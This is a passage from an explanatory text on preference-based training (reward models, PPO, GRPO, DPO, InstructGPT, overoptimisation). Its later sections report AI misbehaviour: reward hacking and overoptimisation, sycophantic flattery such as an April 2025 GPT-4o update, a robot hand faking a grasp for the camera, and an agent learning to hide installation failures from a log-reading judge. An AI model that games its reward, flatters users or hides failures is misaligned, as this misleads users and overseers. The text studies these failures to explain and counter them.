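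The larger change since 2017 is that many comparisons no longer come from people. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. For an instruction such as "start each sentence with the letter g", a developer can generate one answer with the instruction and one without it, and label the first as better. AI models also judge answers, and many new teams use them instead of paying for any human data. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what mixture of human and AI judgements their latest models use. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

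Human annotators have known biases, such as favouring long answers, certain kinds of formatting and flattery. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with the open question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies, since the writer may prefer a reply because it flatters them. Using a separate judge would avoid this, but it makes long conversations impractical to collect because the writer has to wait for the judge's verdict before each new turn.

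## Training a policy against the learned reward

A reward model only scores behaviour, so developers must still train a policy that scores well. They rarely train it from scratch. A chatbot company begins with a language model that already writes passable answers, and a robotics team may begin with a robot that can already do the task. They want the learned reward to improve this starting policy without ruining it.

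### The objective and its solution

A reward model is most reliable for behaviour that resembles what people compared. The standard objective therefore adds up the learned reward and subtracts a cost for moving away from the starting point:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the situation, such as a user's prompt, and $y$ is the policy's action, such as a whole answer. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the starting policy. The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps answers varied, since a policy trained on reward alone can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

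The best policy under this objective has a simple formula. For one prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

because $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The right-hand side looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities under the fraction line don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ fixes that and defines a proper policy:

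$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. We therefore get the optimal policy by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

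Suppose a chatbot gives a curt answer with probability 0.8 and a helpful one with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the multipliers are $e^0 = 1$ and $e^2 = 7.39$. Multiplying the original probabilities by these gives 0.8 and 1.478, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. With $\beta = 0.5$, the second multiplier rises to $e^4 = 54.6$ and the new probabilities are 0.07 and 0.93.

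At $\beta = 1$, the mixture earns an average reward of 1.30 and incurs a penalty of 0.47, for a net of about 0.82. The reference policy earns 0.40 with no penalty. Always giving the helpful answer earns 2 but incurs a penalty of 1.61, for a net of 0.39, which is no better than the reference policy.

Adding 100 to both scores would change nothing, since both multipliers would grow by the same factor and $Z$ would cancel it. Comparisons of answers to the same prompt leave this constant undetermined, which does no harm here.

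The formula also shows that the protection is limited. An answer that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, but a rare answer can become the most likely one if its learned reward is high enough. If the reference policy gives an answer once in a million times and the reward model mistakenly scores it 20 points above every other answer, then at $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives that answer more than 99% of the time. This is an extreme case of overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

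### Approaching the solution by sampling

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a language model, because a 100-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take $10^{400}$ forms. Developers instead let the policy produce answers and nudge it towards those that earn a high reward. For years the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced for simulated robots and Atari games.

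PPO trains a chatbot in rounds. The current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The program subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from each score, which it can compute for any sampled answer. Averaged over many samples, this term equals the KL penalty. Another network, the value function, predicts the net reward, and the actual net reward minus this prediction estimates the advantage. The update then changes each action's probability as COACH does, with this estimate in place of the human signal.

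Generating answers is expensive, so it would save effort to update the policy several times on one batch. Schulman and colleagues found that doing this with the ordinary update often changed the policy destructively. Their remedy uses the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta(a \mid s)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a \mid s)$, which compares an action's probability now with its probability when the batch was fresh. PPO maximises the average of

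$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the estimated advantage, and clipping replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action that started at a probability of 0.2 brings no further gain once it passes 0.24. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way, for example by making a bad action more likely. The full loss then still counts, so later updates can correct it.

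On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82. Replacing it with a KL penalty on each update averaged 0.74 at best, and using neither averaged −0.39 because of a very low score on one task.

Only the KL penalty in the objective ties the policy to the fixed reference. Clipping discourages large moves away from the policy that produced the latest batch, but many small moves can add up to any distance. In the chatbot example, the helpful answer's probability could rise from 0.2 to 0.65 in about seven batches if it grew by 20% per batch.

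The penalty also determines where training settles. At the solution for $\beta = 1$, the curt answer's net reward is $0 - \log(0.351/0.8) = 0.82$, and the helpful answer's is $2 - \log(0.649/0.2) = 0.82$. Neither answer has an advantage over the other, so the updates average to zero. Real training only approximates this, because samples are noisy and the network shares its parameters across all prompts.

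PPO requires running the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function together. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drops the value function. It samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. If two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and incorrect ones 0, the correct answers get an advantage of +0.75 and the others get −0.25. If all eight are correct or all are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

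### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The unknown $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss on recorded comparisons becomes

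$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $h(y)$, the log-ratio, is the logarithm of an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It is the reward model's loss with the policy's own log-probabilities in place of scores, so it trains the policy by supervised learning, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

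In the chatbot example, $\log(0.649/0.2) - \log(0.351/0.8)$ comes to 2, which is the gap between the two rewards. Anyone who has the trained policy and the reference policy can therefore compute the reward gap. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be written using such log ratios, up to a constant for each prompt, which comparisons can't determine anyway.

Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so it implies a 50% chance that either answer in a pair is preferred. Training on each comparison then raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. As with a reward model, the update is larger when the current prediction is wrong. A simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

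The early results favoured DPO. For Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%. However, the largest models had only 6 billion parameters. In the dialogue test, the team couldn't find a PPO model that beat the base model. The results were good evidence that DPO was simpler and worked, but weaker evidence that it was better than well-tuned PPO.

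### What is lost without fresh behaviour

DPO in this form never checks the policy's own outputs. Suppose the data contain only curt and helpful answers, but the policy could also write gibberish. A policy that gives curt, helpful and gibberish answers with probabilities 0.35, 0.65 and 0 has the same DPO loss as one with probabilities 0.035, 0.065 and 0.90, because dividing the first two probabilities by ten leaves the difference between their log-ratios unchanged. Sampling from the second policy would expose the gibberish in the first batch, and the KL penalty would be very large.

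Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that the problem can persist even when the rewards implied by a DPO policy are nearly right for every answer the reference policy gives. The policy can still put some probability on an answer the reference policy never gives, which makes the KL divergence infinite. By contrast, with a reward model whose scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the solution to the KL-penalised objective can't diverge by more than $2R/\beta$. Real language models give every string of words some tiny probability, so in practice the divergence is large instead of infinite.

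DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, which raises the probability of other answers. Song and colleagues show that this can be desirable when both recorded answers are poor, because a model that has learned which features people like may shift towards a better answer that isn't in the data. Without sampling new answers from the model, the developer can't tell whether the probability has gone to better answers or to gibberish.

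One proposed fix keeps DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty computed on newly generated answers, which need no labels. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49, and the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. PPO had a higher win rate in earlier work with a similar setup.

Labelling the fresh answers should help more, because the comparisons then cover mistakes the policy currently makes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO run in rounds, each using new pairs from the latest policy. A better policy produces more of the answers that matter, so the next batch is more informative. In the paper's simplified mathematical setting, cutting the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many comparisons if they all come from the starting policy, but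 only a fixed number of extra rounds with fresh pairs.

In a test on general chat, a model that won 32.0% of comparisons before training won 41.3% after three passes over a fixed set of preference pairs, and 45.4% when it instead trained on fresh pairs in each of three rounds. A reward model labelled the fresh pairs. This is usual because people can't label pairs fast enough to keep up with training, but relying on a reward model gives up some of DPO's simplicity.

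Kim and colleagues also warn against resetting the reference policy to the latest policy each round. Every round then multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. In the chatbot example, two rounds at $\beta = 1$ give 0.07 and 0.93, the same as one round at $\beta = 0.5$, and further rounds bring the larger probability closer to 1. In their tests, an existing method that resets this way got worse after its third round.

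In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they updated the model that generates the training answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and separately on ordinary user requests, where a reward model scored the answers.

| Training | Correct on maths test | Win rate on user requests |
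|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, all answers from the starting model | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, generator updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Training on answers from a recent version of the policy mattered far more than the choice between DPO and GRPO, and the answers didn't have to come from the very latest version. Updating the generator only occasionally is convenient because it lets many machines generate answers in parallel.

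A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, so it is puzzling that training a policy through one can work better than training directly on the comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods give the same policy under ideal conditions, which include perfect optimisation and a reward model that can represent exactly the same preferences as the policy. Of the explanations they consider for the gap in practice, they find the least evidence against the hypothesis that judging an output is often easier than producing one. For example, a modest amount of data may be enough to learn what a good summary looks like, and reinforcement learning can then search for a policy that writes such summaries.

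### InstructGPT

The method became standard for chatbots after OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, a language model that continued text well but often failed to do what users wanted. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and trained the InstructGPT models in three stages, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

In the first stage, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is behavioural cloning applied to text, and the resulting model served as the reference policy. In the second stage, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking of nine answers yielded 36 pairs. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because each answer appeared in several pairs.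 The team solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

In the third stage, the team ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts, using no new human labels and applying a KL penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word). Comparisons determine reward scores only up to an added constant, so before this stage the team shifted the reward model's scores to make the contractors' own answers average zero.

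The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

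Most of the test prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT by about the same margin as those who had. The reward model predicted the choices of contractors outside its training group 69.6% of the time. Contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so there was little room for more accurate predictions.

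PPO training also made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team reversed most of this decline by mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the model learned the stated preferences of a particular group of contractors and researchers, not human values in general.

### Human, AI and automatic judgements together

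Developers have since added two kinds of judgement that need less human labour. In AI feedback, a language model compares or scores answers, often by following written criteria called a rubric, which people supply instead of giving thousands of individual verdicts. With a checked reward, also called a verifiable reward, a program tests the answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running the code.

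*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable by a program wherever possible. A program takes little compute, gives the same verdict every time and isn't affected by flattery. It is also hard to game as long as the check matches the real goal, but that condition is demanding. Code can pass its tests and still be unusable, and no program can check whether advice was kind. The guide accepts that open-ended helpfulness mostly needs a learned judge.

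Training on only one kind of reward can worsen performance that the other would have preserved. Lanchantin and colleagues compared training on each kind alone with training on both. A different version of GPT-4 judged the responses to user requests, so these win rates aren't comparable with those above.

| Reward used in training | Correct on maths test | Win rate on user requests |
|---|---|---|
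| None | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Checked maths answers only | 58.7% | 36.2% |
| Reward model only | 35.0% | 62.8% |
| Both at once | 57.3% | 65.6% |

Training with the reward model alone made the language model much worse at mathematics. Training with both rewards together kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics without reducing performance on user requests. The order of training also mattered, as a model trained on mathematics first and user requests afterwards reached a win rate of 78.8%, but its mathematics score fell to 33.3%. These results come from one fairly small model, so the exact trade-off may not carry over to larger ones.

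Published training recipes combine sources of reward in different ways. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a router sends each attempt at a task to an automatic check, to rubric scoring or to both, and an AI judge takes over if the check fails to run. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learns to predict how a digital environment responds to an agent's actions. An AI judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and some predictions also face an executable test. The developers gave the judge nine times the weight of the test, and found that even this small contribution from the test was effective against attempts to exploit the judge.

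The AI judge may need training too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models score the same answer by the same rubric, and a smaller judge is trained with a reward for matching their median score. The consensus of these models replaces human labels, which makes the judge more consistent but could pass on any bias the models share.

Human comparisons are still used for open-ended requests. *RRC* (2026) trains reward models on 40,500 labelled preferences accompanied by human-written feedback, then uses those models for reinforcement learning. DPO is also used as preparation for sampling-based training. *Thomson* (2026) starts with DPO and follows it with reinforcement learning, first on single steps and then on whole tasks that involve planning and tools.

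The KL penalty has become optional. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) omits it from its experiments unless stated otherwise, even though the reward comes from an AI judge. Clipping or small learning rates may still make the policy change more slowly, but without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to its starting point.

### Adjusting a robot's habits

The same method can adjust a robot that has learned from demonstrations. *FDPP* (fine-tuning diffusion policy with human preference; Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) starts from diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a short sequence of movements by removing the noise step by step. Training such a policy usually takes 100 to 200 human demonstrations per task, so collecting a new set for every change of preference would be slow.

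The method first lets the trained robot act and records the states it passes through. A person then compares pairs of single states, not clips, and a reward model learns from 1,024 labelled pairs per preference. The reward for a sequence of movements is the sum of the predicted rewards for the states it leads to. PPO then adjusts the policy, with a KL penalty towards the original. The exact KL divergence between two diffusion policies is hard to compute, so the penalty uses an upper bound, the sum of the divergences at each noise-removal step.

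The simulation experiments tested three preferences across two tasks. In one task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and the person wanted it to avoid one corner of the workspace. In the other, a robot arm stacks one block on another, and the person wanted the blocks either more closely centred or better aligned.

| Preference | Measure | Before | After | Task success before | Task success after |
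|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out of the corner | Runs that avoid it | 0% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Centre the blocks | Final distance | 3.91 cm | 0.94 cm | 88% | 92% |
| Align the blocks | Final angle | 33.0° | 21.2° | 88% | 96% |

*FDPP* describes the first measure as the share of runs that enter the corner, but the rest of the results fit only if it is the share that stay out. Avoiding the corner also required a detour, and the average run grew from 58 steps to 120. The two stacking preferences agreed with the task, since well-placed blocks are less likely to fall, and the policy succeeded more often.

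All three preferences are simple geometric quantities that a programmer could have written as a formula. This made the results easy to measure, but it leaves open how well 1,024 comparisons would capture a preference that nobody can express that way. Chen and colleagues also had not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

The pushing task shows why the KL penalty matters. The reward model had learned which places the person disliked, but nothing about getting the block to the target. With a heavy penalty, the robot barely changed its route. With a very light one, it satisfied the new preference but became much worse at pushing the block, because only the original policy contained that skill. In a cooperative game, a KL penalty can similarly preserve human players' conventions when the reference policy is a clone of those players.

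## How learned rewards go wrong

A reward model can predict people's recorded judgements well and still train a bad policy. Training the policy changes the behaviour that the model has to score, and it favours any behaviour that the model scores too highly. The judgements can also be mistaken, in which case a model that predicts them more accurately reproduces the mistakes more closely.

### Behaviour the comparisons never covered

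The Pong agents that rallied endlessly came from a test in which Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. A program with access to the score made the comparisons, so human error played no part. The agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, because the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained player misses most balls, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones. If a reward model only penalizes lost points, an agent can do no better than to rally forever.

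Christiano and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments by collecting comparisons throughout training. They asked for comparisons most often at the start and halved the rate each time the length of training doubled. For the Atari games, they also trained the reward model on an initial set of comparisons before the agent began to learn, because the agent might otherwise pick up a bad habit from an untrained model and never lose it.

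These measures keep the reward accurate for one agent's current behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a different agent could learn from the same reward. They trained an agent and a reward model together, then froze the reward model and used it to train new agents from scratch. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied the first agent's training from 1 million to 8 million timesteps without changing the number of comparisons. Longer training improved the first agent but made the new agents perform worse. The team suspects that a well-trained agent mostly produces good runs, so the comparisons are mostly between good runs and the resulting reward model gives an untrained agent little guidance.

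In a small grid world with two rooms, an agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. Trained agents rarely left it, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room. A single neural network trained on them could therefore assign places there a higher reward than anywhere inside. Some new agents trained on a single network's rewards did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the rewards were averaged over five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because averaging reduced the falsely high rewards. Longer training didn't cause the HalfCheetah problem here, so the two failures may have different causes. Both tasks were simple and used computer-generated answers.

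These problems matter to anyone who reuses a reward model, for example to train a larger policy or a new partner. A developer who only wants the trained agent can discard the reward model and ignore them. High accuracy on recorded comparisons doesn't guarantee that a reward model will produce a good policy, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations already distinguish between the two. The direct check is to train a new agent with the reward model and observe its behavior.

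### Overoptimisation

Even a reward model with good coverage has errors, and optimising harder against it exploits more of them. As training continues, the true quality of the answers typically rises for a while and then falls. Tracking this with human judges would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and used the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

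They optimised in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The horizontal axis of their curves is $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which comes to 5.9 for 1,000 answers and only 10.0 for 60,000. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed

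$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the proxy's errors drag it down.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. It returns to the starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$ and returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

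Two mechanisms can make a high proxy score misleading. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better in true quality, because random error accounts for the other 2. High-scoring answers are therefore worse than their scores suggest, but true quality still rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute declines in true quality mainly to the second mechanism, in which extreme answers differ from anything in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

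Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Four passes over the same data were no better than one, but a single pass over four times as much data helped substantially. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

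Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the largest divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

The reasoning treats training as a search for the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The best of $m$ draws improves only in proportion to $\sqrt{\log m}$. The number of comparisons limits how many candidates can be ranked, and the allowed divergence limits how selectively the policy can choose among them.

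Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on $M$ accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak score. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in several cases, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only 41%. The researchers also suggest increasing the allowed divergence in line with $\log M$. They have not yet tested the rule with human labels or with a policy trained by PPO.

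In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that the loss from using a flawed reward grows exponentially as the errors get larger or the KL penalty gets weaker. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is now the weight of the KL penalty, so any error in $r$ ends up in the exponent. Methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, have the same weakness. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimisation in DPO as well as reinforcement learning, and says it can begin before training has finished one pass over the data.

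### What helps against overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues found that the widely used KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given divergence, so adding it worked like stopping training early. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. If the result holds more widely, the penalty limits the damage without raising the peak gold score. The learned reward keeps rising after that peak, so developers need to ask people periodically to judge the latest answers to tell when they have passed it.

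Another approach is to score each answer with several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used such an ensemble cautiously in training, for example by taking the lowest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did better than single reward models. They worked best when their members were pretrained separately, pretraining being the first stage, in which a language model learns from general text. Even those ensembles did not prevent some exploits, because all the members made similar errors. The proof by Monteiro Paes and colleagues fits this finding, since averaging removes unbiased, independent errors but not errors that the members share, such as overrating long answers.

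Fresh comparisons help more because they include the answers that exploit the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If training covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold score is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single round. Using two rounds instead of one adds $0.69\,\beta d$, but using four instead of three adds only $0.29\,\beta d$.

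In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small language models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In the first round, the gold score fell sharply below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, though some overoptimisation remained. Most methods gained little after the third round.

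The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original state every time. Policies that continued from an overoptimised predecessor often failed to recover. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was hardly better than using the newest one, although the ensembles improved considerably with larger reward models. The shrinking gains roughly match the prediction by Gao and colleagues, but this was not a direct test because their formula assumes that each round continues from the last. Keeping the old comparisons may also help with McKinney's problem, since each reward model is then still trained on some examples of how policies behave early in training.

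### People reward what pleases them

All these experiments treat the gold model's scores as correct. Human judgments can be systematically biased, and training on more comparisons then makes the reward model reproduce that bias more reliably.

The best-known case is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed human comparisons of answers, collected by Anthropic. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that endorsed a user's false belief over a correct one. Human preferences are probably not the only cause, because the language model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and optimising against a reward model increased some forms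 of sycophancy and reduced others.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users and, by the company's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model had done well in automatic tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its own diagnosis doesn't establish how much the clicks contributed.

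Later measurements suggest that the problem went well beyond one update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to reward flattery, and more ratings of the same kind would not correct this.

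Correcting this bias requires information that the user's immediate reaction lacks. Developers can ask the model the same question with different stated opinions and check whether its answer changes. They can also have someone other than the user judge the answer, or lower its score for factual errors. A similar bias can arise in cooperative games, where people may credit an agent for their own success.

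### Judges who see only part of what happened

An honest and careful judge can still be fooled. In OpenAI's early work on human feedback, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only looked like it was grasping the ball. The team solved the problem by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what to expect in general. The judge sees observations, forms a belief about what really happened and compares clips by the total reward they expect under that belief. Standard training assumes that the judge saw everything, so it maximises how good the behaviour looks. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the reward as it appears to the judge. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the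 judge overestimates the policy's episodes, counting the rest as zero, and $E^-$ the average underestimate. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

When no policy both looks best and is best, the best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$ than the best policy, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. This means that either its overestimate $E^+$ is larger or its underestimate $E^-$ is smaller. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, because the agent gains by seeming better than it is. They call the second overjustification, because the agent gives up true reward to make a better impression. The theorem holds whenever events fully determine what the judge sees, and it also applies to DPO.

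In one example, an agent has installed one program and may try to install a second, while the judge sees only a log. A successful installation always appears in the log. A failure loses 5 points and normally produces an error message, but the agent can suppress the message. Suppose the judge would take off 1 more point for a hidden failure. If the second program doesn't appear in the log, either the agent never tried to install it, which loses no points, or it failed and hid the error, which loses 6. A judge who thinks these equally likely scores the log at −3, which is better than the −5 for a visible error message. The agent therefore learns to hide its failures. Hiding a failure scores better than showing it as long as the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure below five in six.

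A more suspicious judge can also teach the agent the wrong behavior. A judge who thinks hiding is 90% likely scores the silent log at −5.4, below an openly reported failure. If the second installation would succeed only one time in ten, the agent should skip it, but it learns to attempt it anyway because the judge would take a silent log as a sign of a hidden error. Simulated agents trained on comparisons from such judges switched from hiding errors to reporting them exactly where the theory predicted.

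If designers know what the judge believes, they can build those beliefs into the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four cases where standard training had failed. The method found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons could have revealed how the judge valued each outcome separately. Designers also rarely know a judge's beliefs, so it is usually more practical to show judges more of what happened, as with the robot hand, or to let them ask questions.

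Ordinary training can make language models more misleading, though it is hard to say how often. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 minutes to check an answer about a long text or 10 minutes to check a computer program. People approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF, though correctness barely improved. In one question-answering test, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before the training.

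These figures are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, which is well established. But the study by Wen and colleagues is not a sound basis for estimating the effect of that incentive in normal training.

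### Judges who disagree

The standard method fits one reward to everyone's comparisons, as though they all came from a single person who is somewhat inconsistent at random. Suppose half the judges like short answers and half like long ones. The first group values a short answer at 3, a medium one at 2 and a long one at 0, and the second group swaps the values for short and long. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group prefers medium to short 27% of the time and the second group does so 88% of the time, which averages to 57%. The average is the same for medium against long, while short and long tie. The fitted reward model therefore scores the medium answer only 0.3 points above the other two, as it would if all the judges cared little about length.

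Suppose a policy initially gives three kinds of answer equally often, and we train it with a KL penalty of weight 1.

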